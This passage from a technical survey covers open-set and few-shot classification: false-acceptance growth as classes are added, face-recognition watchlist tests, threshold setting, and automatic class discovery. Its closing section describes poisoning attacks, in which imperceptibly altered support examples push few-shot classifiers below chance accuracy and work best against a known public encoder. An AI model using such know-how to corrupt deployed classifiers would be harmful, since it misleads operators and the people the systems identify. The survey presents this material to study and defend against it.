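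On CIFAR-100, with the classes added in 20 batches of five, ContLoRA ended at 88.6% accuracy with 5.2 points of forgetting. A network trained on all the classes together reached 92.9%. A version that adds up all the adapters, with one of each adapter's two matrices set randomly at the start and then kept fixed, reached 84.6% with 12.9 points of forgetting. Another version, which keeps changing parts of the old adapters, reached 50.8% with 50.8 points of forgetting.

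The averages don't show the trade-off between old and recent classes. On the first batch, ContLoRA ended at 85.7% and the better of the two alternatives at 55.5%. On the second-to-last batch, that alternative led 96.0% to 87.8%. It also led slightly overall on ImageNet-R in ten batches, 75.2% to 73.3%.

ContLoRA took 2.8 hours to train on all 20 batches using one graphics processor, or about eight minutes per batch. Heidari and colleagues estimate 48 milliseconds per image, compared with 28 for a single pass. But the input goes through the network twice, so 56 or more seems more likely.

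ContLoRA's main weakness is choosing the adapters. The frozen encoder ranked the right batch first for 88% of the CIFAR-100 images but only 70% of the ImageNet-R ones. When Heidari and colleagues told the system which batch each image came from and used that batch's adapter alone, accuracy rose to 96.9% and 86.2%. The adapters had therefore kept much of what they had learned, but the system could use it only when the encoder picked the right adapter.

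## How does the risk of false acceptance grow as classes are added?

L2AC accepts an input if any known class gets a probability above 0.5, so each added class is another chance to accept a novel input by mistake. The prototype baseline has the same weakness.

Suppose that each of the m classes wrongly accepts a novel input with probability α, independently of the others. One class rejects the input with probability 1 − α, and all of them do so with probability (1 − α)^m. The chance of a false acceptance is therefore

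F = 1 − (1 − α)^m

With α = 0.001, F is 2.5% for 25 classes, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. When mα is small, F is close to mα, so doubling the number of classes roughly doubles the risk. To keep F at 2.5% with 1,000 classes, an operator would have to lower α to about 0.000025.

### Classes that make the same mistakes

Real classes don't err independently. If the toaster class accepts an air fryer, a class for toaster ovens probably will too. Without independence, F depends on how much the mistakes overlap, but it always lies between two limits:

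max α_c ≤ F ≤ Σ α_c

The overall false acceptance rate, F, is at least the rate of the worst class, because any novel input that class accepts is a false acceptance whatever the other classes do. F equals that rate if the worst class also accepts every novel input that the other classes accept. F reaches its maximum, the sum of the classes' rates, if no two classes accept the same novel input.

For 1,000 classes with α = 0.001, the limits on F are 0.1% and 100%. Suppose that 1% of novel products look much like the shop's own goods, that each class accepts one in ten of these, and that no class accepts any of the rest. The average α is still 0.001, but F can't exceed 1% however many classes are added, whereas the independence formula gives 63% for 1,000 classes.

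When classes differ, the class that accepts the most novel inputs sets the lower limit on F. If a varied class such as gifts accepts 4% of novel products, F is at least 4%, and tightening the other classes can't bring it below that.

Adding a class also changes which inputs are novel, so the false acceptance rate can fall. Suppose a shop's classifier receives 1,000 novel products, 100 of them air fryers, and wrongly accepts 40 air fryers and 9 other products as known, a rate of 4.9%. The shop then adds an air fryer class, which wrongly accepts 5 more of the other 900 products. Air fryers are no longer novel, so the rate is now 14 in 900, or 1.6%.

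How fast F grows for L2AC is unknown. The calculation that gave an upper bound of 23% on its false acceptance rate with 50 known classes gives bounds of 9% with 25 and 41% with 75, but the true rate could barely rise as classes are added. Ter Kuile's teapot test, in which adding a 71st class raised false acceptances from 45.8% to 46.1%, is slightly more informative. Under independence, a rate of 45.8% implies an α of 0.87%, which predicts a rate of 46.3% with 71 classes. The observed rate is close to that, but adding one class is a weak test of the formula.

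### Growth in face recognition

Far better measurements exist for face recognition, where each person enrolled in the gallery is a known class. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* applies the independence formula to systems that compare a photograph with each of N enrolled people separately, as most do. Here α is the false match rate, the chance that two different people match in a single comparison.

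Keeping false acceptances rare with many classes requires a very low false match rate per comparison. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports searches of a gallery of 12 million people for 331,201 people who were not in it. If 0.25% of such searches produce a false match, the rate per comparison is about one in 5 billion.

The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested a system that police use to find people on a watchlist in live video. In NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), 401 volunteers walked past street cameras about ten times each. The watchlist had 180,000 images of about 116,000 other people, and NPL added the volunteers' own images only to measure correct recognition.

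| Threshold | Volunteers recognized when listed | False alerts, 180,000 images (measured) | False alerts, 18,000 images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 0.05% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0.017% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 0.005% |

The last column is one tenth of the one before it because NPL assumes that the false alert rate grows in proportion to the size of the list. On that assumption, if an operator's list grows from 18,000 images to 180,000, the false alert rate at a threshold of 45 rises from 0.12% to 1.20%. To return to 0.12%, the operator would have to raise the threshold to between 55 and 60, which would lower recognition from 94% to between 87% and 89%.

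Scaling down this way is probably too optimistic, because one volunteer can resemble several people on the list. If a volunteer resembles three people on the long list, a random tenth of it includes at least one of them 27% of the time, not 10%. In a test of another system, NPL (2023) found ten scores above 0.60 between different people, all from four volunteers, one of whom matched five different faces. The 2026 test logged only the best match for each appearance, so we can't tell from it how often a volunteer resembled several people. But its 48 false alerts at a threshold of 45 came from 27 volunteers, and if the alerts had fallen at random, they would have affected about 45 volunteers.

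The risk also depends on which classes the operator adds. NIST replaces the single rate with one for each pair of groups. For a person from group i, with n_j enrolled people from group j,

FPIR_i ≈ Σ_j FMR_ij · n_j

where FMR_ij is the false match rate between the two groups. As *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) points out, people from groups with many members in the gallery therefore face more false matches. The same applies to products. If each of 40 appliance classes accepts a novel appliance with probability 0.002, the total is about 8%. Another 40 appliance classes would raise it to about 15%, while 40 furniture classes would hardly change it.

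Misidentification grows too, but more slowly. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) found that the share of enrolled people whose own entry ranks first falls linearly with the logarithm of gallery size, while measures based on single comparisons stayed stable. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews such studies and explains that false-match scores rise as the gallery grows, while true-match scores hardly change. NIST attributes the higher scores to the larger number of similar people in the gallery.

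Some systems keep the false positive rate about the same at any gallery size by adjusting each score to the gallery's contents. Grother and colleagues note that the score for a true match then depends on who else is enrolled, a weakness that OSNN shares.

### What L2AC's 0.5 means

The way Xu and colleagues trained the meta-classifier gives its fixed threshold of 0.5 a precise meaning. Let e be the evidence for one class, meaning the input together with its k nearest examples. Let f₊(e) be the likelihood of that evidence when the input belongs to the class, and f₋(e) its likelihood when it doesn't. Because training gives the positive and negative pairs equal total weight, the expected loss for an output p is proportional to

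−f₊ log p − f₋ log(1 − p)

This is lowest where f₊/p = f₋/(1 − p), which gives

p = f₊ / (f₊ + f₋)

An ideal meta-classifier returns 0.5 when the evidence is equally likely for a true match and a false one. An output of 0.96 means the evidence is 24 times as likely for a true match. The formula doesn't include the number of known classes or the share of novel inputs, so 0.5 means the same with five classes as with 5,000.

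An output of 0.5 means an even chance of a true match only if half of all such comparisons are true matches. To get the odds of a true match given the evidence, an operator has to multiply the ratio f₊/f₋ by the odds before seeing the evidence. If only one in ten comparisons of this kind is a true match, an output of 0.5 means a 10% chance, and it takes 0.9 to reach 50%. The negatives in f₋ also come from the classes most similar to each product, so using the formula to compare a garden hose with kettles applies it to a kind of comparison the network rarely saw in training.

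A higher threshold can limit false acceptances in theory. Suppose the system accepts an input only if f₊ is at least t times f₋. The total probability of the accepted evidence under f₋ is then at most 1/t of its total under f₊, which can't exceed 1. So α is at most 1/t, and m classes together have a rate of at most m/t, even if their mistakes aren't independent. With 100 classes, a limit of 5% requires t = 2,000, or an output threshold of 0.9995. At a threshold of 0.5, t is 1, so the limit is 100% and provides no guarantee.

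Trained networks can fall well short of this ideal. Mojžíšek and Hůla's jointly trained system had 69 known bird species and a threshold of 0.999. It accepted 35% of novel birds, but would have accepted at most 7% with ideal outputs and the same weighting as L2AC. The network may have been overconfident, or the novel species may have been harder to tell from known ones than the training negatives were.

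### When most inputs are novel

Even with a fixed false acceptance rate, the reliability of an accepted label depends on how many inputs are novel. If π is the share of novel inputs, a the share of them that the system accepts, and h the share of known inputs that it accepts, the fraction of accepted inputs that are novel is

πa / (πa + (1 − π)h)

Take a system that accepts 5% of novel inputs and 95% of known ones:

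| Novel share of all inputs | Novel share of accepted inputs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 99% | 84% |

In the third row, 900 of the 1,000 inputs are novel and 100 are known. The system accepts 45 of the novel inputs and 95 of the known ones. The classifier is the same in every row. A test with equal numbers of known and novel inputs, the usual mix in few-shot research, is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a label when novel inputs are common.

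On the busiest day of filming for the NPL test, an estimated 38,000 people walked past the cameras on Oxford Street in London. At a threshold of 55 and with 18,000 images on the watchlist, NPL expects one false alert per 5,700 people, or about seven that day. If three people on the watchlist had walked past, the system would have recognized two or three of them. Roughly 70% of its alerts would then have been wrong, even though fewer than 0.02% of passersby would have triggered a false alert.

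Grother and colleagues distinguish uses by how often a match is expected. Most people who scan their face at a gym are members, while most people who apply for a passport are not in a database of fraudsters. The threshold can also depend on how many alerts the staff can check. In one example, a passport office receives 10,000 applications a day and can review ten alerts an hour. It might aim for a false positive rate of 0.024, which gives 240 false alerts a day, as many as the staff can review in 24 hours.

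### Setting the threshold

One option is a separate threshold for each class, as in DOC. Chen and colleagues tried this with the four tests they apply before accepting a photograph of an aircraft. With limits fitted to each class, the system accepted 24% of the novel aircraft to which its classifier had given a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 58% when all classes shared one set of limits. The separate limits also rejected more known aircraft (70% against 65%), but this difference is probably too small to explain the whole gap.

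Extreme value theory, which OpenMax applies to each class separately, can also help set the threshold as classes are added. A novel input is falsely accepted if its highest class score exceeds the threshold, and the theory describes how the highest of many values is distributed. For a long list of classes, how far the threshold must rise depends on how quickly the false acceptance rate falls as it does. In the 2026 NPL test, the rate roughly halved with every 3.5-point increase in the threshold, so each doubling of the list should require about another 3.5 points to keep the rate constant.

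Such a rule can fail for the rarest and highest scores, which may have a different cause from the rest. In Grother and colleagues' test, the systems missed a steeply rising share of enrolled people once the threshold was strict enough to stop nearly all false matches. The remaining false matches involved twins, other lookalikes and people enrolled under two names, among others. The two best systems missed 3% to 5% of enrolled people when one false positive was allowed per thousand searches.

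Conformal methods set a threshold by ranking scores, without assuming anything about how they are distributed. Suppose an operator holds back 19 kettles from the stored examples. If a new kettle is drawn from the same source, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the lowest score. A threshold at the lowest of the 19 scores therefore rejects new kettles at most 5% of the time. With only five kettles held back, that limit rises to one in six, or 17%, so the method isn't much use for classes with few examples.

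This limits only false rejections. To limit false acceptances, the operator needs novel inputs. One could take 99 products from classes not on the list, run each against the whole list, and set the threshold just above the highest score. Another novel product would then be accepted at most 1% of the time. Because each product is compared with the whole list, the threshold accounts for both the number of classes and the overlap in their mistakes. L2AC's operator could repeat this procedure after every change to the list without training anything.

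The guarantee depends on future novel inputs resembling the 99 products used to set the threshold. If those products are garden hoses and wedding invitations, the threshold will be too low for air fryers. Products from the same class also tend to get similar scores, so 99 products from three classes provide much less evidence than 99 from different classes.

Both guarantees are averages over the possible sets of held-back examples, so they may not hold for the particular set an operator picked. PAC ("probably approximately correct") methods add a confidence level. If the true rate of false acceptance is ε, the chance of seeing none in N independent trials is (1 − ε)^N. An operator therefore needs 299 trials without a false acceptance to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%.

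NPL saw no false alerts in 3,988 walks at a threshold of 63. If the walks were independent and NPL had fixed this threshold beforehand, the false alert rate would be below 0.08% with 95% confidence. But each volunteer walked past about ten times, and someone who resembles a person on the list probably does so on every walk. Counting each of the 401 volunteers only once raises the upper limit to 0.74%. Grother and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for each person once. With more than 331,000 searches, they could be 99% confident that the true rate was below 0.115% when the measured rate was 0.1%.

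A system can also check more than the best score. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) takes the person whose photograph ranks first in a search and checks where that person's other enrolled photographs rank. If the match is real, the others should also rank high, whereas a chance resemblance may involve only one photograph. A classifier trained on these ranks worked with four face recognition systems, including on blurred and low-resolution images. L2AC's vote over five neighbours uses the same kind of evidence.

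### Flagging doubtful decisions

An operator who can't find a threshold with acceptable error rates can pass the doubtful cases to a person. A simple measure of doubt is how close an input's best similarity is to the threshold, calculated as |s(x) − τ|. Erlygin and Zaytsev argue that this doesn't account for inputs that lie between two known classes, or for inputs worded so vaguely that their embeddings are unreliable.

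Their method, HolUE, estimates both. It treats each known class as a cluster of directions around its prototype and novel inputs as spread evenly over all directions. Before seeing the input, it assigns a probability β to "novel" and divides the rest equally among the K known classes, so each gets (1 − β)/K. For a known class to be more probable than "novel", the evidence must favour it by a factor of more than

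Kβ / (1 − β)

This factor grows with the length of the list and the expected share of novel inputs, neither of which is reflected in L2AC's threshold of 0.5. A second part of the model estimates how reliable the embedding is. A small network trained on the system's past errors then combines the two estimates.

Erlygin and Zaytsev measured how well the score detects errors of all three kinds. They removed the most doubtful inputs step by step, up to half of the total, and tracked the F1 score of the rest. On the resulting scale, 1 means the method removes errors first, and 0 means it does no better than random removal.

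| Texts | FPIR | Distance from threshold | Reliability of embedding only | HolUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (requests) | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| CLINC150 (requests) | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| PAN (authorship) | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| PAN (authorship) | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 0.1 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| AGNews (topics) | 0.2 | 0.42 | −0.02 | 0.41 |

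HolUE helps most at strict thresholds. At these thresholds the simple distance can be worse than chance, probably because many errors are known inputs that score far below the threshold and so count as clear rejections. HolUE is hardly better than the simple distance at an FPIR of 0.5 on CLINC150 and slightly worse at 0.2 on AGNews, although Erlygin and Zaytsev describe it as better throughout.

Part of the advantage may come from the final network, which was trained on labelled errors, whereas the simple distance was not trained at all. On Yahoo Answers, the model of the known classes on its own scored the same as the simple distance at every FPIR tested. A fairer baseline would be a small network trained on the simple distance and the reliability estimate.

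### Novel inputs close to a known class

Some novel inputs are much harder to reject than others, which the formulas so far do not account for. In the 2023 NPL test, the highest score between unrelated people was 0.653. A pair of identical twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, within the usual range for two photographs of the same person. A threshold high enough to separate the twins would have rejected many genuine matches.

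Chen and colleagues study the equivalent among birds, aircraft and everyday objects. Because softmax only compares the known classes with one another, an unfamiliar bird that resembles a nighthawk more than any other known species can get a confidence near 1 without being a typical nighthawk. On a set of 100 known and 100 novel bird species, a softmax classifier accepted 16% of all novel birds, but 44% of those it gave a confidence of at least 0.9. High-confidence errors are the most harmful in a system that sends only low-confidence cases to a person.

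To compare the methods fairly, Chen and colleagues set each one to reject the same share of known inputs. ViM, the strongest of the older methods, measures how far an embedding departs from the directions in which known examples vary. Each cell gives the percentage of confident novel inputs accepted, then the percentage for all novel inputs.

| Images | Known inputs rejected | Softmax | ViM | Chen and colleagues |
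|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26.1 / 9.7 | 24.6 / 12.9 | 19.8 / 11.6 |
| Aircraft | 70% | 32.6 / 11.6 | 9.7 / 7.8 | 7.1 / 8.8 |
| ImageNet, similar categories | 24% | 84.7 / 24.1 | 36.0 / 11.6 | 33.6 / 12.7 |

The proposed method accepts the fewest novel inputs with high confidence in every row, but it never has the lowest false acceptance rate over all novel inputs. On the birds, plain softmax has a lower overall rate. The choice of method depends on whether somebody checks the uncertain cases. All the methods also reject a large share of known inputs at these settings.

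Inputs far from every known class are easier to reject. Chen and colleagues tested the bird and aircraft versions of their system on photographs of textures, and neither version accepted any. A developer who tests only on such images could wrongly conclude that false acceptance is no longer a problem.

Adding classes probably increases the share of novel inputs that closely resemble a known class. It may also make the tests for individual classes less useful. In the ImageNet test, which had 500 known classes, examples from different classes overlapped so much that these tests contributed little. A score that left them out accepted 32.3% of the confident novel inputs, slightly fewer than the full method.

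### A better AUROC with more false acceptances

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can improve even as the system accepts more novel inputs at a fixed threshold. Suppose the system accepts inputs with similarity scores above 0.7. Two known inputs score 0.65 and 0.90, and two novel ones score 0.40 and 0.68. The known input scores higher in three of the four known-novel pairs, so AUROC is 0.75, and the system accepts neither novel input. After an update, the known inputs score 0.90 and 0.95, and the novel ones score 0.72 and 0.80. AUROC rises to 1, but the system now accepts both novel inputs.

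Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' ImageNet test, a recent method called CADRef had an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.846 for softmax. Yet at their default thresholds, CADRef accepted 24.3% of novel images and softmax accepted 21.7%. CADRef accepted more because its threshold was more lenient, rejecting 10% of known images while softmax's rejected 26%. When both thresholds were set to reject 24% of known images, CADRef accepted 13.4% of novel images and softmax accepted 24.1%.

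Which method is better can depend on the threshold. On the birds, softmax had a higher AUROC than ViM, 0.852 against 0.826, but at a threshold that accepts 95% of known birds, softmax accepted 82% of the novel ones and ViM 62%. At a stricter threshold that accepts 59% of known birds, softmax accepted fewer novel birds than ViM, 9.7% against 12.9%. Operators therefore have to compare methods at the false rejection rate the application can tolerate, and with about as many classes as they plan to use.

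## How do rejected inputs become new classes, and what if bad examples get in?

L2AC keeps rejecting air fryers until somebody stores labelled examples of them. Xu and colleagues assume those examples are available, but in practice the rejected inputs are the obvious source. A person can label them, or the system can group them itself. Mistakes in either process enter the known set and affect later decisions.

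### Asking a person

In the invented test with kettles and toasters, the system rejected 275 products, of which 240 were novel and 35 were kettles or toasters. A person who labels all 275 can store the novel ones under new names and return the other 35 to their classes, but they never see the 60 novel products the system accepted.

New classes are built from rejected inputs, so examples of a new class accumulate more slowly the more it resembles a known one. If the system wrongly accepts 5% of garden hoses and 80% of air fryers as known products, a shop that wants five examples of each needs about 5 hoses but 25 air fryers to come in. Checking a random sample of the accepted products as well would help find the ones the system missed.

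Willes, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Embeddings for Few-Shot Open World Recognition*, assume that the true label arrives after every prediction, so false acceptances come to light too. Their method, FLOWR, starts from a probability that the next input belongs to a new class. It uses a Chinese restaurant process, a model in which each customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people there, or sits at an empty one. In its standard form, after t labelled inputs, of which N_c belong to class c,

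P(class c) = N_c / (t + a)

P(new class) = a / (t + a)

where a is a constant. With a = 5, the probability of a new class is 5% after 95 inputs and 0.5% after 995.

FLOWR combines these probabilities with how well the input's embedding fits each class. It models a known class as a bell-shaped distribution around a mean, and a new class as a much wider distribution that covers the places where class means tend to lie. An input far from every known class fits the wider distribution best. If its label is then a new class, FLOWR creates that class from the wider distribution and this one example. If the label is a known class, FLOWR extends that class's boundary to include the input.

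The formula assumes that new classes become rarer over time. That may suit a car that drives in one city, but not a marketplace where sellers keep inventing products. FLOWR detected novel classes up to 12% better than earlier methods on versions of miniImageNet and tieredImageNet in which classes appear one after another. Willes and colleagues measured this with the H-measure, which they prefer to AUROC because AUROC implicitly weights errors differently for different classifiers.

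### Finding groups among the rejected inputs

Shu, Xu and Liu (2018), in *Unseen Class Discovery in Open-world Classification*, automated the grouping. They trained DOC together with a second network that estimates whether two images belong to the same class, much as L2AC's matching network does for two products. The second network learns only from known classes, but Shu and colleagues expected what it learned to carry over to novel ones.

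Shu and colleagues' system starts with each rejected image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the largest distance between any image in one and any image in the other. Merging stops when the distance between the two closest clusters reaches a limit. Shu and colleagues set this limit using four held-out classes, where the system could check the number of clusters against the true number of classes.

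They tested this on handwritten digits (six known, four novel) and on a larger set of characters (33 known, ten novel).

| | Digits | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged correctly, both images from known classes | 99% | 97% |
| Pairs judged correctly, both from novel classes | 70% | 81% |
| True number of novel classes | 4 | 10 |
| Clusters found if rejection were perfect | 5 | 10 |
| Clusters found among the images actually rejected | 6 | 14 |

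Shu and colleagues conclude that wrongly rejected images hardly affect the count. That conclusion is too strong for the characters, where the count rose from 10 to 14. About a third of the rejected characters belonged to known classes, so some of the extra clusters may duplicate those classes. Others may be fragments of novel classes, and the results don't show which clusters are which. The system had also accepted more than half of the novel characters as known, so those never reached the clustering step.

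The clusters often contained images from more than one class. K-means, a standard clustering method, sorted the images better, but it needs the number of clusters in advance. Shu and colleagues therefore suggest using the pair network to count the classes and k-means to form them.

They also point out that what counts as one class depends on the classes the system already has. A system trained on dog breeds will probably separate two new breeds, while one trained on dogs, chickens and cows will probably put both breeds in one class.

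Li, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Few-shot Novel Category Discovery*, use the known classes to set this level of detail directly. One of their methods merges clusters until the next merge would put two known prototypes in the same cluster, which would be too coarse. The other, UKC, runs k-means repeatedly, splitting clusters that contain two or more known prototypes or are unusually large, until no such clusters remain.

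Their tests had five known classes, with five examples each, and five novel classes. The table gives UKC's percentage accuracy on known classes, then on novel ones. For novel classes, the scoring matches clusters to true classes in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

| Images | 15 new images per class | One new image per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90.9 / 77.8 | 70.0 / 86.6 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 87.5 / 81.4 | 79.9 / 86.7 |
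| Birds | 92.5 / 79.1 | 74.8 / 81.4 |
| Cars | 57.2 / 40.3 | 29.6 / 92.8 |
| Aircraft | 57.3 / 41.8 | 30.4 / 91.6 |

With one image per class there is nothing to group, so a system can score well on the novel classes by treating nearly everything as new. On cars, UKC recognized only 30% of the images from known classes, while a plain prototype classifier recognized 86%. Creating a new class for every known image the system fails to recognize would fill its list with duplicates, so there is good reason to wait until several similar inputs have arrived.

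In another test, with 20 novel classes, increasing the known classes from five to ten raised accuracy on novel classes by 3 to 15 points but lowered accuracy on known classes by 4 to 11 points, although Li and colleagues describe this as an improvement on every measure.

Bhavaraju, Basiri and Nicholson (2026), in *General Supervised Learning Framework for Open World Classification*, group rejected inputs by the mistakes the classifier makes on them. If the classifier rates many rejected products as most likely toasters and next most likely blenders, those products may form one new class. The system adds that class to its training data and retrains without human involvement. Accuracy rose by 27 to 69 percentage points, but this was compared with a classifier that couldn't name the new classes at all, which is easy to improve on. The method could also merge two new classes that resemble the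 same known ones.

### One admission rule, step by step

Finding a cluster doesn't settle whether it deserves a place on the list. Vazgecen, Sestito and colleagues (2026), in *Non-frontal face recognition using GANs and memristor-based classifiers*, give a complete rule for this. Their system recognizes faces in drone footage, stores one prototype per person, and works as follows:

1. It measures the cosine distance, one minus the cosine, between a new face's embedding and each prototype. If the smallest distance exceeds a threshold, the face is unknown.
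2. An unknown face joins a buffer if at least one face already there lies within a radius ε. Otherwise it starts a new buffer.
3. When a buffer holds enough faces, the system looks for dense clusters in it. A face with enough neighbours within ε is a core point. Core points within ε of each other form a cluster, together with the faces around them, and the remaining faces count as noise.
4. If the largest cluster holds at least a set share of the buffer, the system registers it as a new person, with the cluster's mean as the prototype. If not, the buffer keeps collecting.
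5. If the buffer contains a second cluster, the system registers it as another person instead of averaging two people into one prototype.

The radius is a chosen percentile of the distances between training images of the same known person. This assumes that a new person's photographs vary about as much as those of known people.

Suppose the largest cluster must contain at least 60% of the faces in a buffer, and the buffer holds 12 faces. If eight form one cluster, three form another and one is noise, the largest cluster has 67%, so the system registers two people and ignores the last face. Three faces are enough for the second person because the 60% requirement applies only to the largest cluster. If the 12 faces come from two people with six each, neither cluster reaches 60% and the system registers nobody, even though each person has twice as many faces as the second person did in the first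 case.

The rule also doesn't check whether the new person is already registered. If the drone captures a known person from an unusual angle often enough, those images could form a dense cluster outside the threshold and become a second entry for that person.

Vazgecen and colleagues tested registration on one new person with seven images, in a simulation of the hardware. The images of the 11 known people came from drone footage and those of the new person from a studio collection, which probably made the new person easier to tell apart. The test shows that the mechanism can work, but with only one new person it can't measure how often the mechanism creates duplicates or mixes people up.

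### Clusters of unusual particle collisions

A much larger test comes from particle physics. The Large Hadron Collider produces up to 40 million collision events per second, and its detectors must decide almost at once which to keep. Rozanov, Laatu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time event-level zero-shot learning at 150 ns*, trained a small encoder on 25 known kinds of event. An event has to pass two novelty tests. First, it must lie far from ordinary background collisions. Second, it must lie far from all 25 known kinds, according to the score

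s(x) = min over c of (log d_c(x) − median_c) / spread_c

where d_c(x) is the distance from the event to its tenth-nearest stored example of kind c. The median and spread describe the same distance for other events of that kind. Dividing by the spread lets one threshold serve both compact and varied classes.

The two tests together let through 0.23% of background events and at most 2.7% of any known kind. They let through 12% to 37% of events from certain hypothetical particles that travel a short way before decaying, and up to 29% from heavy particles that decay into pairs of electrons or muons. A clustering program without access to labels then found two main groups:

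- 327 events, of which 97% came from the heavy particles;
- 543 events, of which 80% came from the longer-lived ones.

Rozanov and colleagues tried 27 settings of the clustering program. All 27 produced a cluster with at least 90% heavy-particle events, but only three produced one with at least 85% longer-lived events.

These groups correspond to what the detector records, not to individual kinds of particle. In the first cluster, the most common simulated process accounts for only 26% of the events. Registering that cluster as a class would combine several processes that a physicist might want to keep separate.

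The tests also let through at most 3.3% of events from any of 28 standard processes absent from the encoder's training, because these processes resemble known ones. When Rozanov and colleagues chose a different set of known processes, the tests let through 2.5% of heavy-particle events with muons, down from 26%, and 44% of longer-lived events, up from 24%. The choice of known processes therefore determines which new classes the system can discover.

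The simulation used equal numbers of events of each process. In the real collider, background events are overwhelmingly common, and 0.23% of them would still be tens of thousands per second, so the clusters would probably be much less pure. Rozanov and colleagues ran the novelty tests and the clustering offline, and did not add the clusters as new classes.

### How errors feed back into the known set

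Suppose the shop's system stores every product it accepts, to keep its classes up to date. In the earlier example, the system rejected an air fryer because its vote for toasters, σ(4r₁ + 3r₂ + 2r₃ − 5), was only 0.40. Suppose the system then accepts an unusually toaster-like air fryer and stores it as a toaster. The next ordinary air fryer has a similarity of 0.90 to the stored one.

| Air fryers stored as toasters | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | p |
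|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

A single wrong example in the toaster class is enough to make the system accept ordinary air fryers as toasters, and each one it stores makes it more certain to accept the next. Once the class contains two wrong examples, it scores 0.93 for an air fryer, the same as the correct air fryer class scored in the earlier example. Adding an air fryer class later may therefore not fix the problem.

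If an air fryer is stored as a toaster by mistake, the ranker picks that example whenever another air fryer arrives, even if there are 100 correct toasters on file. A prototype is less sensitive to a wrong example, unless it is averaged from only a few examples. Adding one wrong example to five correct ones moves the mean 17% of the way towards the wrong one.

The face recognition system updates its prototypes with a moving average, which gives each new image the same weight no matter how many came before it. With a weight of 0.1, seven wrong images in a row would make up 52% of the prototype. To prevent this, Vazgecen and colleagues let an unlabelled image update a prototype only if the underlying neural network independently classifies it as the same person. But the network has no output for people registered after training, so it can't confirm images of them.

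Wrong examples build up faster when most inputs are novel, because false acceptances make up a larger share of what the system stores. Storing only inputs that a person has confirmed avoids this but requires more labelling.

False rejections lead to duplicate classes. If the system rejects many travel kettles and then groups them, it may create a second kettle class. In L2AC, kettles are then split between two labels.

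Duplicate classes do more harm in other methods. OSNN tends to reject inputs that lie close to two classes, so a duplicate kettle class makes it reject kettles, which then go back to the clustering step. Li and colleagues' method stops merging when two known prototypes would join. With two kettle prototypes, it would stop early, leaving the other rejected products in many small groups that could become further duplicates. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly such errors build up over many rounds of automatic additions.

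### Merging, deleting and refreshing classes

An operator can look for duplicate classes by testing the stored examples of each class against every other class. If L2AC accepts most examples of class A as members of B, and most of B as members of A, the two are candidates for merging. A person should still decide, since the shop may want travel kettles in their own category.

Merging two classes in L2AC means giving their stored examples the same label, which can make the system accept inputs that both classes would reject separately. Suppose a product's three highest similarities are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.20 to examples in one class, and 0.65, 0.60 and 0.20 to examples in the other. The votes are 0.29 and 0.45, so both classes reject it. In the merged class, the three highest similarities are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. The vote rises to 0.72, and the product is accepted. With prototypes, averaging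 the two classes may produce a point that resembles neither, so it can be better to keep both prototypes under one label.

Deleting a class is simple when a person maintains the list, but a system that adds classes automatically may undo the deletion. If the shop stops selling toasters and deletes the class, later toasters go into the buffer, form a dense cluster and come back as a new class. To prevent this, the operator could keep the toaster examples under a label that means "reject".

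Stored examples also make mistakes reversible. If an operator finds an air fryer image among the toaster examples and deletes it, the toaster class behaves exactly as it did before the image was added. A moving average mixes each image into the prototype, so undoing one mistake requires a record of every update.

Classes need fresh examples as products and photographs change. If storage is limited, the operator has to choose which old examples to drop. Dropping the oldest lets a class follow these changes, but it can also let a run of wrong examples replace the correct ones. Keeping a few confirmed examples permanently would limit this problem.

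### Corrupted examples

Someone may also deliberately add bad examples to the known set, which researchers call poisoning. In a system like L2AC, the stored examples define the classes, so changing them changes decisions even if the network's weights are protected. The risk is greatest when examples come from outsiders, such as sellers on a marketplace.

*Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2020) considers an attacker who alters the example images of one class so that the classifier assigns genuine images of that class to other classes. The altered images still look like the class to a person and still resemble one another to the classifier, so an admission rule that only checks whether examples form a tight cluster could approve them. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021) still described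 the research on such attacks as limited.

*Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2021) found that imperceptible changes to the stored examples could push a few-shot classifier's accuracy below chance. Changing only a small part of them still lowered accuracy significantly. Training the classifier on attacked examples made it significantly more robust.

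The attack depends heavily on the attacker knowing the system. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) altered a fifth of the examples. The attack worked very well against the exact model they had used to prepare the changes. It was much weaker against the same type of classifier with a different encoder, and several attempts to improve it failed. An operator who uses a public encoder unchanged loses this protection, because an attacker can download the same one.

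#### Defences

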